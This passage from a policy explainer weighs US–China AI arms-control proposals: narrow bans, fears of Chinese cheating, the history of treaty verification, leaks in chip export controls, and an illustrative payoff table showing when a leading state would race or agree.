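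Koonin would accept narrow agreements banning autonomous weapons with no meaningful human control, the use of AI to design biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces. The model for these agreements is the screening of DNA orders, where the dangerous product has few peaceful uses. Such bans would be easier to sign than a limit on computing power, but harder to check, because random checks would probably miss a few forbidden answers. Governments might agree on the worst uses sooner, but they would have to trust each other more.

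Koonin's colleague Niall Ferguson, a historian, draws the opposite conclusion from the history of nuclear crises. He considers the race between the United States and China dangerous enough to justify a rapid détente built on AI arms control.

### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, set out the case behind NIPP's warning that China would cheat on an AI treaty while American courts enforced it at home. They also argue that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain from any rule that slowed the leader. They cite Germany's secret rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance.

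Skeptics doubt that inspectors could help, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no change that anyone could count. They also fear that shared institutions would spread the technology, as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s spread nuclear materials and training that some countries later used for weapons. They would have the United States deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and cloud services for as long as it can. Estimates of how long the American advantage will last range from five to ten years.

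The history they cite supports a narrower conclusion than they draw. They acknowledge that other governments knew Germany was breaking the Versailles treaty and chose not to act, so the failure was in the response. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ weapons programme under a treaty with no inspectors. It also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. Verification exists because states may intend to cheat, and an agreement with inspectors in Chinese data centres would not depend on Chinese courts.

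The evidence on chips also weakens their alternative, a policy of pure denial. Dodge and Hochberg describe a fraud case in Singapore over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking the same chips through cloud services. If export controls leak this badly, denial has a verification problem too. Denial also works only while the United States controls the supply chain. If that control lasts only five to ten years, Washington has more to offer in a negotiation now than it will later.

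Their remaining argument is that the United States is more open than China. Journalists, courts and whistleblowers would help expose an American violation but would do much less to expose a Chinese one. If each side carried out the same number of inspections, the United States would therefore know less about China than China knew about the United States. American negotiators would have reason to ask for more access, which China would have reason to refuse.

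### What if the leader expects to stay ahead?

Nuclear limits worked partly because neither superpower could hope to escape the other's weapons. Daley concedes that AI may be different. If a large lead brought lasting dominance, the country behind would welcome an agreement that gave it warning of its rival's plans, but the country ahead would have no reason to join.

Invented figures can illustrate what this argument depends on. Suppose an agreement is worth 20 units to the leading country. If it races instead, it may win a lasting advantage worth 100, cause a catastrophe in which it loses 200, or gain nothing.

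| What the leader believes | Chance of a lasting advantage | Chance of catastrophe | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its lead will probably last | 50% | 10% | 30 | Race |
| The same, but AI is more dangerous | 50% | 20% | 10 | Agree |
| Its lead is fragile | 35% | 10% | 15 | Agree |

Even a government confident of its lead in AI may prefer an agreement if it fears losing control of its own technology. A leading government that dismisses this danger will agree only if it doubts its lead.

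The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues, like IAPS, that even very capable AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear arsenal in one strike. He adds that it could not stop every weapon in flight either. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, and the defender could use decoys and move its weapons at random. If so, winning the race is worth less than the argument assumes, because the loser could still threaten annihilation. The leading country could still gain much wealth and conventional military power, which might be reason enough to race.

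Beliefs about the balance of power may matter more than the balance itself. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that a state might attack a rival's AI projects because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were impossible. That fear gives the state that is behind a strong interest in verification, and the state that is ahead an interest in reassuring its rival. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in an American lead has made it easier for him to approve talks with China. The same confidence would make him less willing to sign anything that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.
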